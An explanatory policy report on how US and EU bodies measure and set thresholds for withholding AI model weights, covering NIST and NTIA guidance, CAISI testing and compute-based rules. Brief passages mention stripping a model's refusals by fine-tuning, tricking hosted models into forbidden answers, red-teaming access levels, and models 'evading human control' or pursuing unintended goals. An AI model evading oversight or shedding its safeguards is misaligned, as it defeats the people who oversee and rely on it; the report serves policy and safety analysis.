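# Government metrics and thresholds for deciding when an AI model's weights should not be openly released

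## Open release and the parts of a threshold

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Such models are popular with business. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to them, citing lower AI costs across industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Open-weight models also worry governments, because the biology and programming skills that make a model useful to a laboratory or a software firm could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

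At some level of ability, a model may be too dangerous to release openly. Governments have not agreed where that level lies or how to measure it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) wrote that government bodies consider restricting open release one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear mechanism for acting on that view.

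### Weights and what people can do with them

A language model uses a very long calculation to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, often many billions of them. During training, the developer's computers run the model on a huge number of examples and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The weights are then stored in a set of files, and anyone who has those files, the necessary software and a suitable computer can run the model.

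Many developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted service. Users type into a website, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), without receiving the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, change the filters, close an account or shut down the service.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model itself without anyone's permission. The most common way is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new data. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, gives the example of adding text from a language that the original training left out. People can also change a model without new data by storing the weights at lower precision so that it runs on a smaller machine, removing some of the parameters, or merging several models into one. NTIA notes that all of these techniques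 take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The same techniques can remove a model's built-in refusals.

Users of hosted services can do some of these things too. They can trick a model into answering forbidden questions, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API. But they do this on the developer's machines, where the developer may notice. No one is monitoring a person who runs a model at home or on rented servers. That privacy appeals to hospitals and banks with confidential records, but it also helps criminals avoid detection.

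"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Open-source release traditionally includes the code and data as well as the weights, and Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch without them. The difference matters less for judging danger, because someone who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights far more than the original training data.

### Why publication is final

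If a developer deletes a model's weights from its own site, people who have already downloaded them still have their copies and can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A developer can release a safer version later, but it cannot make people switch to it.

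Licences help only a little. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

The company that hosts a model can carry out a government order to restrict access to it, but no company can do this for a model whose weights have been published. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new hosted model from Anthropic (Brennan Center, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to the administration requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

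Some writers think governments can still restrict access to a model after its weights are published. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could reach all of these firms. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work at this stage if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Controls are more practical for very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres that are easier to find than a laptop.

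The objection holds for ordinary companies, since a government could probably make a published model so awkward to use that most of them would drop it. This would have much less effect on a determined group with its own hardware or a host abroad, and Tech Policy Press itself identifies offshore facilities as the real enforcement problem. Safety thresholds are mostly concerned with such groups, so the developer's decision before publishing is the one that matters.

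### The options between closed and open

Developers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. The main ones run roughly as follows.

| Release option | What outsiders get | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Anything, including deleting the model |
| Hosted service for vetted users | Answers from the model | Screen users, monitor them, change filters, withdraw access |
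| Hosted service for the public | Answers, and sometimes fine-tuning through an API | Monitor use, change filters, close accounts, shut the service down |
| Weights for vetted researchers | A copy of the weights under an agreement | Enforce the agreement |
| Downloadable weights | A copy for anyone, usually with a licence | Publish a newer version, pursue breaches of the licence |
| Weights, code and training data | The means to study and rebuild the model as well | The same as for downloadable weights |

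Zhang puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become publicly available, because the developer then loses every control it would have over a hosted model. Sharing weights with vetted researchers falls just short of that boundary, but those weights can quickly become public. In early 2023, a language model that Meta had offered to approved researchers leaked onto the public internet within days.

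A developer can also release a model in steps, which is known as staged release. It might start with vetted users, open a hosted service some months later, and publish the weights last. The pauses give researchers time to study the model and find problems while the developer can still respond. NTIA cites an estimate that useful research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. However, observing how people use a hosted model with its filters on may reveal little about what they would do with a modified copy.

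### Four public bodies and their powers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the United States' national measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods and helps industry and government agree on standards. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. According to the Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*, it gives other federal agencies guidance on their standards work but does not control that work.

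The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office within NIST that tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department changed its name and priorities. It was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential order of September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). This report uses "CAISI" for all periods.

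NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with CAISI that provide for testing before release. CAISI also evaluates foreign models, but it may be able to test them only after they are published. The Chinese company Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 when CAISI assessed it, so the assessment could inform people about the model but could not prevent its release.

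The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, over three times its staff, and more influence within its own government. Neither institute has direct regulatory powers, and nobody in the US federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

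NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In that role, it wrote a report on open-weight models in 2024.

These bodies can measure, evaluate and advise, but none can forbid a developer to publish a model. The US government's current review system does not formally give anyone that power either. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to submit "covered frontier models" for voluntary review before release. A model is covered if it reaches a certain level on classified tests of cyber ability. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make such vetting compulsory.

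Practice may be starting to differ from the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Commerce Department also has coercive powers that the measurement institute within it lacks, and it used export controls against Anthropic's hosted models. According to Transformer, CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

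### Guidelines, standards and binding rules

The bodies' output also varies in how binding it is. NIST has drafted two guidelines, which give advice on good practice that developers can legally ignore. The first covers running automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that a computer can score. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents the guideline as voluntary for evaluators and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The newer draft covers uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, and is open for public comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

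A technical standard is a specification that interested parties have agreed on and that is precise enough for an outsider to check whether a product or procedure meets it. Most standards are voluntary. Federal law (U.S. Code, 2024) directs NIST to support "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" standards and guidelines for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure.

A binding rule is a law, regulation or order that people must obey or face a penalty. The European Union's AI Act is a binding rule, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guideline that helps developers comply with the Act.

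Voluntary documents can later become compulsory. NIST already writes minimum requirements for federal agencies' own information systems, under the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*, and the government makes contractors that handle certain sensitive information follow NIST security standards. If NIST published a threshold for open release, it would be advisory at first. Congress, a regulator or a government purchasing office could later refer to the threshold and use its own authority to make it compulsory.

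### The five parts of a threshold

A threshold is a measured value that triggers a stated response when a model reaches it. AI companies' own safety policies already take this form, and Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments. The following invented government rule, much simpler than a real one would be, will help explain what a complete threshold needs.

> Before publishing a model's weights, the developer must have independent evaluators test it on a fixed list of 20 simulated network break-ins. The evaluators may fine-tune the model and must allow it five attempts at each break-in. If the model completes 10 or more break-ins, the developer may offer it only as a hosted service. A technical board reviews the list and the threshold every year and publishes its reasons.

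The rule has five parts: what evaluators measure (break-ins completed), the test conditions (fine-tuning, five attempts), the cut-off value (10), the response (hosted service only), and who may revise the rule (the board).

Without a defined measurement, the rule would apply to something like "dangerous hacking ability". One evaluator might set written questions about network security while another staged real intrusions, and they could easily disagree about the same model. Even with a fixed list of tasks, there is a choice between measuring performance on that list and estimating performance on similar tasks in general. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST makes this distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. A model that completes 11 of the 20 break-ins scores 55% and is clearly over the threshold, but only because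 the rule is about those 20. If they are a random sample of all similar break-ins, the usual 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22), so the model's general success rate might be anywhere from 33% to 77%.

The conditions matter at least as much. A model might have a 20% chance of completing any one of the break-ins on a single attempt, with each attempt independent of the others. Given one attempt at each, it will complete about 4 of the 20. Given five, its chance of completing a particular break-in at least once rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and it will complete about 13. The same model falls on different sides of the line depending on the number of attempts, so a developer that may choose the conditions can often determine the result.

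If a threshold has no cut-off value, evaluators will report a result such as "13 out of 20" to officials who have no agreed way of interpreting it. Some may be alarmed by the 13 successes and others reassured by the 7 failures, and they will be arguing after the launch date has been set. NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift cover how to measure, which helps with the first two parts of a threshold. Choosing a cut-off of 10 rather than 5 or 15 is a different sort of decision, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

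If the rule named no response, a developer could learn that its model had completed 13 break-ins, publish the weights anyway and still comply. The response also has to suit the kind of release. Telling a developer to fix the problem within 30 days is sensible for a hosted service but useless once the weights are out. The response can be less strict than a ban. Under the company policies Zhang describes, crossing a lower threshold may restrict a model to verified users, and crossing a higher one may keep it from the public altogether.

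The power to revise is the part of a threshold that rule-writers are most likely to forget. A threshold for AI models that nobody can change will soon be too strict or too lax. The break-ins may turn up in training data, so that models complete them from memory. Evaluators may discover better methods. Another developer may publish an equally capable model, after which holding this one back achieves much less. But a threshold that the developer can change is hardly a constraint, since a company facing a competitor could raise the cut-off from 10 to 15 the week before a launch. The invented rule gives the power to revise to a board that must publish its reasons. The board could still give way to pressure, but outsiders could see that the number had changed and read the explanation.

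## What NIST and NTIA have advised on open release

The US government's advice on open release goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. In section 4.6, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models "for which the model weights are widely available" and to report on their risks, benefits and possible regulation. NTIA did this work. In section 4.1, he asked for guidelines on testing such models, and CAISI, part of NIST, wrote them.

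Both agencies worked from the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. This makes the definition suitable for open-weight models, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. The order also set a compute threshold for reporting to the government, but the threshold did not restrict open release.

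### NTIA's answer in July 2024

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) draws on 332 public comments. The agency considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to conclude that they would never be appropriate.

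NTIA considered only marginal risk, and a risk had to pass three comparisons to count. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or other technology such as search engines, and beyond what people could already do with existing open models. For example, a dangerous recipe that is easy to find with a search engine would fail the second comparison, even if an open model also provides it.

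Few risks passed all three tests in mid-2024. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It considered the added cyber risk unclear and thought phishing might be the largest part of it in the near term. These findings cover the models available then, which are now more than two years old.

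Timing was the harder problem, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their results are of little use for judging the next one. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" the models were out. It also argued that banning releases would cut off much of the research needed to judge the risk. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that the government would learn about open models partly from releases it could not undo. NTIA's solution was to look for warning signs elsewhere, mainly in closed models.

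### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed a three-step cycle that begins with collecting evidence. The government would standardise audits of AI models and, where it had the authority, compel them. It would pay particular attention to closed models that were more capable than the open ones, since open models were likely to gain the same abilities later. It would also set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and publish the results as far as possible.

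In the same step, officials would draw up a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to manipulate the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy a material needed for a weapon. NTIA was most interested in leading indicators, which give warning of abilities that open models do not have yet.

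The second step is to evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with their thresholds. NTIA warned against relying on model size. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which does meet it, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, performance on particular tasks and number of users. It did not specify how much each factor should count or combine them into a score.

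The third step is to act. The strictest response would keep a model from the public, and a milder one would allow a hosted service but no downloads. The government could also leave the weights unrestricted and intervene at a later stage, for example by controlling physical materials or improving email filters. Crossing one of NTIA's thresholds means only that the government should consider intervening. NTIA also wanted the marginal risks to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits before the government restricts access.

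### A sample decision grid

In an appendix, NTIA worked through the risk that AI models will let more people make a weapon, so that a malicious person inside the country eventually does. The two indicators are how much specialist education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help and how hard the materials are to get. The table gives the options officials would consider in each case. "Weights" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for certain classes of model. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API.

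| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
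| Specialist supplier, light legal burden | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting weights is an option in 11 of the 16 squares and the only option in two. In those two, the law already regulates the materials heavily, so further controls on them may add little. In the other nine, officials could control the materials instead and allow the weights to be released openly.

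The thresholds here are steps on a scale. A model crosses one when, for example, it brings the weapon within reach of people with a master's degree as well as those with a doctorate. Someone would still have to define "within reach" by deciding what share of graduates must succeed with the model's help and how long they may take. The grid contains measurements, cut-offs and responses, but not the test conditions two evaluators would need to place the same model in the same square. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the process and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

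### The lag between closed and open models

NTIA recommended measuring the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. It put this time at "months or years". A restriction works best before any open model has the ability, so the runway is roughly how long the government has to decide whether to impose one.

Suppose a closed model first completes a certain network attack in January and an open-weight model matches it in October, giving a runway of nine months. If officials need three months to test the ability and four to agree on a response, they finish with two months to spare. With a runway of six months, they would be a month late.

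NTIA suggested comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time to see when an open model was about to catch up. The length of each lag is known only once it has ended, and past lags are only a rough guide to the next. The method also assumes that closed models reach dangerous capabilities first. If an open model did so instead, there would be no earlier closed model to serve as a warning, and the developer's own tests before release would be the last chance to notice the danger.

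### What NIST asked of developers

NTIA's advice was for the government, while NIST's was for developers and went through two drafts. The first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), came out in the same month as NTIA's report. The draft is a set of voluntary guidelines with seven objectives. As an example of how they apply, suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and it worries that ransomware gangs will use the model against hospitals.

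Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse before building the model. The company writes a "threat profile" that names the gangs that might misuse the model, the task they would use it for, and the abilities they would need. It estimates how often the gangs might try this, how much damage a successful attempt would do, and how much the model would add to the tools they already have. Since the model does not exist yet, the company forecasts its abilities from those of similar models.

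Objective 2 is to decide how much risk is too much. NIST recommended that developers "define a risk threshold for each identified threat profile", taking the model's benefits into account. Developers set these thresholds themselves and may revise them, and one reason NIST gave for revising them was an increase in expected benefits. A developer could easily justify a revision just before a launch by raising its estimate of the benefits.

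Objective 3 is to prevent theft. If the company is relying on secrecy to keep the risk down, it should halt development until it can protect the weights well enough. This matters even to a company that plans to publish its weights, because it will not know whether it can do so safely until it has finished testing. If the tests go badly, a stolen copy would be as hard to recall as a published one.

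Objective 4 is to measure the risk. The company can begin with cheap automated tests, which may show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, it runs more expensive tests. NIST advised evaluators to consider what an attacker could do with the weights and other software tools, and to allow for the possibility that attackers would try harder than they had. The company should also hire a red team, people who try to misuse the model as an attacker would.

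NIST advised developers to find the minimum level of access at which a red team succeeds, from limited use through an API to possession of the weights. This advice is especially useful for decisions about open release. If the team can attack a simulated hospital with the weights but not through the hosted service, the company has a specific reason to offer the service and keep the weights private.

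Under Objective 5, a developer should increase access, for instance by "deploying a model via API or releasing its weights", only when it has adequately managed the misuse risk. At a minimum, the risk must be within the developer's own tolerance. Otherwise the developer should consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. NIST also suggested a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to misuse the model after its release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

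Objective 6 is to watch for misuse after release and respond to it. Once the weights are published, the company loses most of its means of doing this, as NIST acknowledged, and has to look for other signs, such as a pattern of similar attacks. NIST also advised these developers to plan how they would take cases of misuse into account in future releases. This may protect hospitals from the next model, but it does little about the one already released.

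Objective 7 of NIST's guidance is transparency. NIST advised developers to publish their test methods and results, except for details that would themselves be dangerous. It also wanted them to share information with recipients independent enough to expose failures publicly. It suggested sharing documents, including the developers' risk thresholds, with the public or with selected parties.

### What changed in January 2025

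The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), kept the seven objectives with slightly different names. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the main changes, which include more emphasis on marginal risk, new material for developers of open models, and long appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse.

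NIST's first draft already covered marginal risk by having developers compare a model's help with that of other available tools. In the second draft, NIST made marginal risk part of the scope, so the guidelines now apply to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". This helps developers whose models are behind the leaders. If the misuse risk from an existing, widely used model has proved manageable and the new model does clearly worse on relevant tests, the developer may not need an expensive study of its own. NTIA had cautioned, when discussing marginal risk, that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

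Other changes made the guidelines easier for open developers to use. NIST added "if necessary" to the title of Objective 3, so that developers would not have to guard weights that pose no particular danger. It noted that small developers might apply the practices differently from large ones. It also assigned some of the work to the platforms that host models, which can set terms of service and report misuse. It advised developers of open models to keep a channel for reports of misuse and to work with the platforms against versions altered for harmful purposes.

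NIST's clearest advice on weights is in a table of possible safeguards, where it suggested deploying a model through an API to understand its effects before making the weights available. NIST warned in both drafts that publishing the weights severely limits a developer's options for rolling a model back. The second draft puts this warning beside the suggestion to release the hosted service first and the weights later.

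Several other passages became milder.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected abilities, considering the organisation's "risk tolerances" |
| Risk still too high before release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Safeguards that cannot control the risk | Change the development plan, or do not develop the model at all | Change the development plan, including a delay if necessary |
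| Sharing risk information | Choose independent recipients who can expose failures | Share with other developers and organisations as appropriate |

The most important change here is that by January 2025 NIST had dropped its July 2024 recommendation that every developer define thresholds for acceptable risk. NIST still advised developers to record why they believe a release is within their risk tolerances, but they could do this after seeing the test results. An outsider then cannot tell whether a developer set its tolerances before seeing the results or chose them in light of the results. NIST did not list the dropped recommendation among its key updates.

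### The appendices on weapons and cyberattacks

The chemical and biological appendix begins with the people who might misuse a model, from a lone amateur to an organised group with some funding. NIST then asks which barriers the model could lower for each of them. These barriers may be technical, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment, practical, such as obtaining equipment, or psychological, such as believing the project is too difficult to attempt. A model that removes the technical barriers may add little risk if the person still cannot get the materials.

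Of the tests described in the appendix, NIST generally preferred uplift studies as evidence of what people could do in reality. In these studies, one group works with the model and another without it. NIST said the number of participants should be large enough to "rule out concerning effect sizes", but it did not define a concerning effect. If 10% of novices completed a laboratory procedure unaided and 15% completed it with the model, a large study could show that the difference was real, but not whether five percentage points were too many.

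NIST also sorted abilities by how much legitimate use they have. It classed helping someone evade the checks that companies make on DNA orders as predominantly harmful, and laboratory assistance as having both great benefits and serious potential for harm. It suggested matching safeguards, from basic identity checks for abilities with many legitimate uses to highly restricted access for predominantly harmful ones. These tiers are sensible for a hosted model, but they can't restrict access once a developer publishes the weights.

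In the cyber appendix, NIST described three ways a model could increase attacks. It could save attackers time, raise their success rate, or let more people take part. As an example of the first, the agency said that if a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 25% more attacks. To see why, suppose each attack takes 10 hours and the model saves two. In a 40-hour week, the attacker can now fit in five attacks instead of four.

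The next step is to multiply the increase by the damage that such attacks already cause. If ransomware cost hospitals a hypothetical $400 million a year, the model would add about $100 million. NIST noted that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The added damage might be lower if the extra targets are harder to break into, or higher if cheaper attacks attract more criminals. For rare disasters, the agency suggested multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood.

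The appendix also covers giving defenders a head start. A developer could give trusted organisations early access to a model that finds software flaws, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers discover them. But NIST cautioned that organisations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive them. A few months of early access might therefore do little for a hospital with outdated equipment, even if it helps a large bank a great deal.

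### No number in either draft

Neither draft contains a numerical threshold for releasing a model or its weights. In the drafts, "tens of billions of parameters" helps determine which models the guidelines cover, and the 20% and 25% in the cyber appendix illustrate a calculation. NTIA's report has no numerical cut-off for restricting weights either.

The company with the hospital problem could therefore follow the guidelines carefully, estimate that its model would add $100 million of harm a year, and still not know whether to publish the weights. Two companies with that same estimate could make opposite decisions, and both would have followed NIST's advice if each stayed within its own risk tolerance.

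There were good reasons to be cautious about setting a national threshold, because the measurements behind it could have made it badly wrong. In both drafts, NIST warned that test results may not carry over to real conditions and that the link between a model's abilities and harm is uncertain. It also noted that many developers lack the specialists to assess weapons risks. These are weaker reasons for no longer asking developers to set their own thresholds. A company that is unsure of its measurements can choose a cautious threshold and leave a margin, and it has more reason to do so before it sees the results than after.

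### What commenters asked for

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, argued in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that the science of measuring misuse risk was too limited to support everything in the draft. It suggested that NIST give technical guidance where it existed and label the other practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models as if they were alike. In the second draft, NIST moved some way towards SIIA's position. It accepted that the state of the science might make some objectives difficult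 to achieve in full, in which case the practices would mainly help developers make progress towards them.

SIIA had already argued to NTIA that openness is a matter of degree and that weights are only one of the system components a developer can share. Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, which often disagree about AI regulation, made similar points about degrees of openness in their comments to NTIA. GitHub, which hosts software projects, added that most material posted online remains obscure unless platforms help it spread. If so, monitoring the platforms would catch much of what matters, but it could still miss a criminal group, which needs only one copy of the weights to use a model.

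Think tanks had more specific requests. The Center for Data Innovation, in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. It also asked for attention to networks of AI agents, where one case of misuse could cascade, and for a mechanism to report incidents after release. The first draft already advised developers to report misuse to incident databases, so in requesting this mechanism the Center was partly asking for something stronger than advice to individual companies.

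In its response to NIST's first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended arranging the objectives by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that places them around the life cycle.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. NIST left accidents outside the scope of both drafts. This is a gap for open release because a developer cannot recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous even in well-meaning hands.

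### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft. NIST did not withdraw the draft at first, and when it updated its announcement in February, it still invited comments until 15 March. NIST had also cited other authority for the guidelines, including the National AI Initiative Act, which the president could not revoke.

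Work on the draft also seems to have continued after CAISI was renamed in June 2025. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that described the project as still active as of August 2025. It is unclear whether NIST has since finished the guidelines, replaced them or let them lapse. NIST's more recent drafts, on automated benchmarks and uplift studies, develop methods that the appendices to NIST AI 800-1 covered more briefly.

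The fate of NTIA's monitoring cycle is also unclear. Biden's order asked for a report but did not oblige the government to follow the report's recommendations. NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Parts of the proposal now exist in other forms. CAISI's agreements with developers could give early warning of abilities that will later reach open models, and its tests of foreign models add evidence about those that are open. Neither amounts to the portfolio NTIA proposed, with indicators, thresholds and responses written down for each risk before a dangerous model arrives.

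## Training compute as a threshold

NIST and NTIA set no numerical threshold for open release, but regulators in Washington and Brussels have set thresholds for training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Their main thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Counting the operations

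For most language models, a developer can estimate total training compute from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (words and word fragments), both of which it chooses before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

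An auditor could check a training compute figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, they do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in all.

In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls for the Commerce Department, called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It reasoned that, for a given model design, more compute tends to produce a better model. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before training begins. A regulator that knows the budget can arrange tests months before there are weights to publish. This is an advantage for decisions about open release because much of the evidence arrives after publication.

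A rule also has to define which operations count. BIS included fine-tuning but left out the collection and curation of training data. The EU's AI Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the same model may have different totals under the two rules.

### Three rules and their treatment of open weights

| Rule | Line | Effect of crossing it | Open-weight models | Status |
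|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the Commerce Department | Same duty as closed models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Lose the open-source exemption | In force |
| US export classification 4E091 (January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or more if open models become powerful enough | Developer needs a licence to export the weights | Exempt | Abandoned in May 2025 |

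Under Biden's order, a company training a model above the compute threshold had to tell the government about the training, who owned the weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. It could then publish the weights.

The EU has two training compute thresholds. The lower one helps determine whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The European Commission raised it from 10²² FLOP in its draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final version, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company that offers a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still meet the other two.

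Many open-weight models do not qualify for this exemption. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and that the licence cannot be limited to research or non-commercial use. The exemption also does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Exceeding the threshold does not by itself bar a developer from publishing the weights, but the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to meet these obligations.

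Training compute can overstate or understate a model's risk, and the EU AI Act allows for both errors. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (Bird & Bird, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*).

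People who modify someone else's model become responsible for it as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the threshold would not cover the modification that matters most for misuse.

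The American export rule did the most to protect open release because it covered only closed models. BIS would have required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. It chose that threshold because the weights of models below it were already stored all over the world, and government experts expected the next generation of models to make it considerably easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. BIS would normally have refused a licence, but it made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 other places, subject to security conditions.

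Published weights needed no licence, however much compute was used to train them. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said the rule did not inhibit their publication in any way. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a large model to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online. BIS defended the exemption on the grounds that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now".

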